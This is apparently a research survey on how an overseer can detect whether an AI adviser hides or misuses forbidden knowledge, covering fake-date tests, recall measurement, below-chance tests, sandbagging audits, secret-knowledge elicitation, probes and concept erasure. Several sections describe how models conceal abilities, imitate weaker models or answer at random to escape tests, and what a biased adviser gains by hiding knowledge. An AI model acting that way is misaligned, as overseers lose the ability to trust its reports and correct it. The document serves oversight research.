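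The later questions might have been harder, so the researchers compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered that period and GPT-5.1's did not. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions that neither could have known, GPT-5.1 did slightly better (0.21 against 0.23), so better forecasting ability alone doesn't explain DeepSeek-V3.2's lead. Human forecasters also found the two main groups of questions about equally hard, scoring 0.232 and 0.243.

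These results count against the strongest form of the fourth premise. An overseer can measure how much forbidden knowledge improves an AI's answers if the overseer has comparison cases where the AI can't have that knowledge. But the measurement is an average over hundreds of questions, so the overseer can learn little from it about one plant. These models also had no reason to do badly on purpose.

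### Changing the date and keeping the figures

*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) describes a test that needs no comparison group and doesn't require knowing the right answer. The researchers give a model the US interest rate, growth and inflation at some past date and ask for a forecast one year ahead. They forbid it to use anything it knows from after a cutoff three years before that date. Then they repeat the prompt with the same figures and cutoff, but give the date as February 2030. A model that obeyed would use only the figures and its older knowledge, so its forecasts should be the same in both cases.

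They ran the test on Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, with 80 past dates and 100 forecasts per prompt. All three models failed both this test and a version in which the cutoff is the forecast date itself, as in most economic research. The second version also detects legitimate knowledge of conditions at the time, which a model won't have when it forecasts the real future.

The figures for November 2008 were growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%. The models mostly interpreted them as the start of a recession when given the true date, but gave more weight to the risk of inflation when given the date 2030. DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its recession forecast without citing any forbidden event, and its argument looked sound until one compared it with the 2030 answers.

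Failing the test doesn't prove that forbidden knowledge leaked, because a model may respond to dates for other reasons. Qwen3 Instruct's growth forecasts, for example, varied with the month. Eliseev and Seleznev found that the forecasts usually changed much less between different future dates than between real and fake dates. Passing doesn't prove ignorance either, because a model could use the same forbidden knowledge for both real and fake dates.

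Headquarters could adapt this test to its anonymous memos. It would keep every figure that bears on capacity and change the incidental details that might identify the region, such as a description of the harbour. If the recommendation changed, the AI would be using something beyond the figures, and headquarters could compare the size of the change with the margin of 1/24.

### Separating recall from use

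In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) measure separately whether a model remembers an outcome and whether that memory affects its forecasts. They give Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day. The model may also answer "unknown". They measure recall as the total probability the model assigns to "up" and "down".

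In July 2020, for example, Kodak announced a large government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. When asked about that day without being given any news, the model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up".

The researchers then had the model classify 91,357 news headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good, neutral or bad for the share price. When the model recalled nothing about the following day, a headline it rated good was associated with a return 0.14 percentage points higher than one it rated neutral. When it was certain that it knew the outcome, the difference was 0.30 points. In a second application, which is closer to headquarters' problem, the model predicted companies' investment from earnings calls. Recall strengthened those predictions too, but by less.

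Recall fell almost to zero for dates after the model's training data ended in December 2023, which is good evidence that recall measures memory. The evidence that memory improved the forecasts is weaker, because heavily reported days are easier to remember and headlines may also matter more on those days. The 2024 data include no well-remembered days to compare, so they can't settle this. The model's classifications still predicted returns in 2024, so memory can't explain all of its success.

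### What an adviser gains by hiding knowledge

The recall test works only if the model gives the answer when it knows it and says "unknown" when it doesn't. Enough correct answers to rule out luck prove that the model knows the answers, but a wrong answer or "unknown" could come from a model that is ignorant or from one that is hiding what it knows.

A biased adviser can gain much by hiding what it can infer. Suppose the AI can always tell which half of any interval contains the state, and b = 1/8. If headquarters knows about this ability and coarsens the signal accordingly, the AI's expected loss is 1/48, or about 0.021. If the AI has hidden the ability, headquarters still shows it which quarter of the range contains the state and trusts its reports. The AI's expected loss is then only 7/768, or about 0.009, while headquarters' loss is more than three times what it would be if it knew.

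A score well below chance can reveal knowledge. Psychologists who suspect a patient of faking memory loss give a test with two options per question. Someone who remembers nothing gets about half right, so a score far below half suggests that the patient knows the answers and is avoiding them. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried this on three small language models, using questions with ten options. When told to underperform, none scored significantly below the 10% expected from guessing in any subject. One model mostly chose the fifth and sixth options, regardless of their content. Two models could avoid right answers when told to pick the least likely option, and one of them then scored 2.4% in economics. An AI that wanted to hide its knowledge could escape this test by answering at random.

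A model can also hide its abilities by imitating a weaker model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team train five models, some of which hid their abilities in tests, and a second team try to identify which ones did. Models trained to copy a weaker model's answers escaped detection by people who could only prompt them and read their output. The second team classified only one of the five models correctly before it was allowed to train them, and two afterwards. Models also sometimes recognise tests and behave differently in them.

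### Training a copy to answer

Training was good at removing the concealment but helped little with detecting it. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct answer from the same test restored the full performance of every model that had been hiding its ability, while training on other tests did not. The same method sometimes improved models that had hidden nothing, which made it hard to distinguish them from models that had.

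That confusion matters less to headquarters, which wants to know what the AI could infer and doesn't need to prove deceit. It could take past folders where it knows whether a rival was closing a plant, train a copy of the AI on some of them, and test the copy on the rest. If the copy is right 80% of the time, the original is probably close to being able to do the same. If the copy does no better than chance, that is more reassuring than the original's denial, but a different training method might still have succeeded. The researchers had also built the concealment into their models, and they warn that it may be easier to remove than concealment a model develops on its own.

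Changing the prompt is sometimes enough to reveal knowledge that a model denies having. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to give advice suited to the user's gender while denying that they knew the gender. When the researchers started the model's answer with the opening words of a confession and had the model continue it, a smaller model that read the result could identify the gender more than 90% of the time.

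Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied concealment that researchers hadn't created for an experiment. Chinese developers train their models to avoid certain political subjects, and Qwen3 models often make false statements about these subjects but occasionally answer correctly. Training on unrelated examples of honesty produced more true answers, though no method removed all the false ones. When judging their own answers, the models picked out false ones almost as well as an uncensored model did. The researchers could check the answers against known facts, but an overseer who doesn't know what the AI has inferred can't tell how much the AI still hasn't revealed.

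### Reading and erasing internal states

An AI that uses a fact must represent it somewhere in its internal activity, so an overseer with access to that activity might find the fact without asking the AI. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise something from the model's internal activity. In the auditing game, probes correctly indicated deception in one model on many tests, but they also gave false alarms on harmless quirks such as double negatives. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) summarises later work as finding that probes vary by model and generalise poorly across types of deception. Cywiński and colleagues also found that a model can refuse a question without activating the secret internally, which leaves a probe with nothing to detect.

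Finding a fact inside a model also doesn't show that the model uses it. Probes read grammatical categories best from the earlier layers of the language model BERT, but removing those categories did the most damage in layer 11.

That experiment comes from *LEACE* (2023), which introduced a method for erasing a concept from a model's internal numbers so that no linear reader can recover it. A linear reader multiplies each internal number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and guesses from the total. The paper proves that such a reader can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every internal number has the same average whether or not the concept applies. LEACE makes these averages equal with the smallest possible change. Applied to BERT's representations of short biographies, it reduced linear readers to chance at guessing the person's gender, while accuracy at predicting their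 profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

Nonlinear methods can still recover information when the averages are equal. Suppose two internal numbers are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and they match if the rival is closing its plant and differ if it isn't. Each number averages 0 in both cases, so no weighted sum reveals the closure, but their product is 1 if the plant is closing and −1 if it isn't. In Xu and colleagues' framework of usable information, the guarantee holds only when V, the set of prediction methods, is limited to linear ones.

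A language model is not a linear reader of its own internal numbers, so the proof doesn't cover the adviser itself. Still, there is some evidence that linear erasure affects models. When the researchers erased grammatical categories from every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions had no measurable effect. Models evidently rely on a good deal of information in linear form, but they may also use information in other forms.

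Later methods also aim to stop nonlinear readers. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) found that nonlinear readers still beat chance by 8 to 14 percentage points after the best earlier methods. With their own method, the readers they tried did about as well as chance. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) guarantees protection against nonlinear readers if what remains is statistically independent of the concept. An overseer with a limited number of past cases can only estimate whether that condition holds. The LEACE researchers conjecture that no feasible method can block every reader without destroying other information, unless the overseer knows in detail how the data arose.

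Even perfect erasure would have to continue for as long as the AI works. If headquarters erases the closure from the AI's internal activity only once, the AI can infer it again from the two memos still in the folder.

### Testing with another model

Headquarters could instead ask a different model what the folder reveals, since a model with no stake in the decision has no reason to hide anything. Entity neutering uses this kind of test when it rewrites a text until a second model can't name the company. But the tester's failure doesn't show that the adviser would fail too, because the adviser may reason better or may have read a magazine interview that the tester hasn't.

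Making the tester more like the adviser helps it know what the adviser knows, but doesn't make its answers more honest. A copy of the adviser has read the same interview, but it may also have the same bias and the same reason to answer "unknown". Headquarters may have better grounds to trust a different model, perhaps because it is older and simpler, but that model is likely to miss more of what the adviser can infer.

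The number of clean results an overseer needs depends on how often the test misses a leak. With three intervals and b = 1/8, the design beats delegation with a ceiling if the AI exceeds the margin in fewer than 4.5% of cases. If the test caught every such case, about 65 clean results from randomly chosen cases would establish this with 95% confidence. If it caught half of them, the overseer would need about 130. If the AI could always evade the test, no number of clean results would be enough.

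Headquarters can estimate the miss rate by deliberately revealing the closure in some folders and counting how often the tester notices. This works well for a tester that fails through lack of skill, because headquarters can plant leaks of varying difficulty and see where the tester starts to miss them. But headquarters can't plant a clue that only the adviser would understand, since it would have to understand the clue first.
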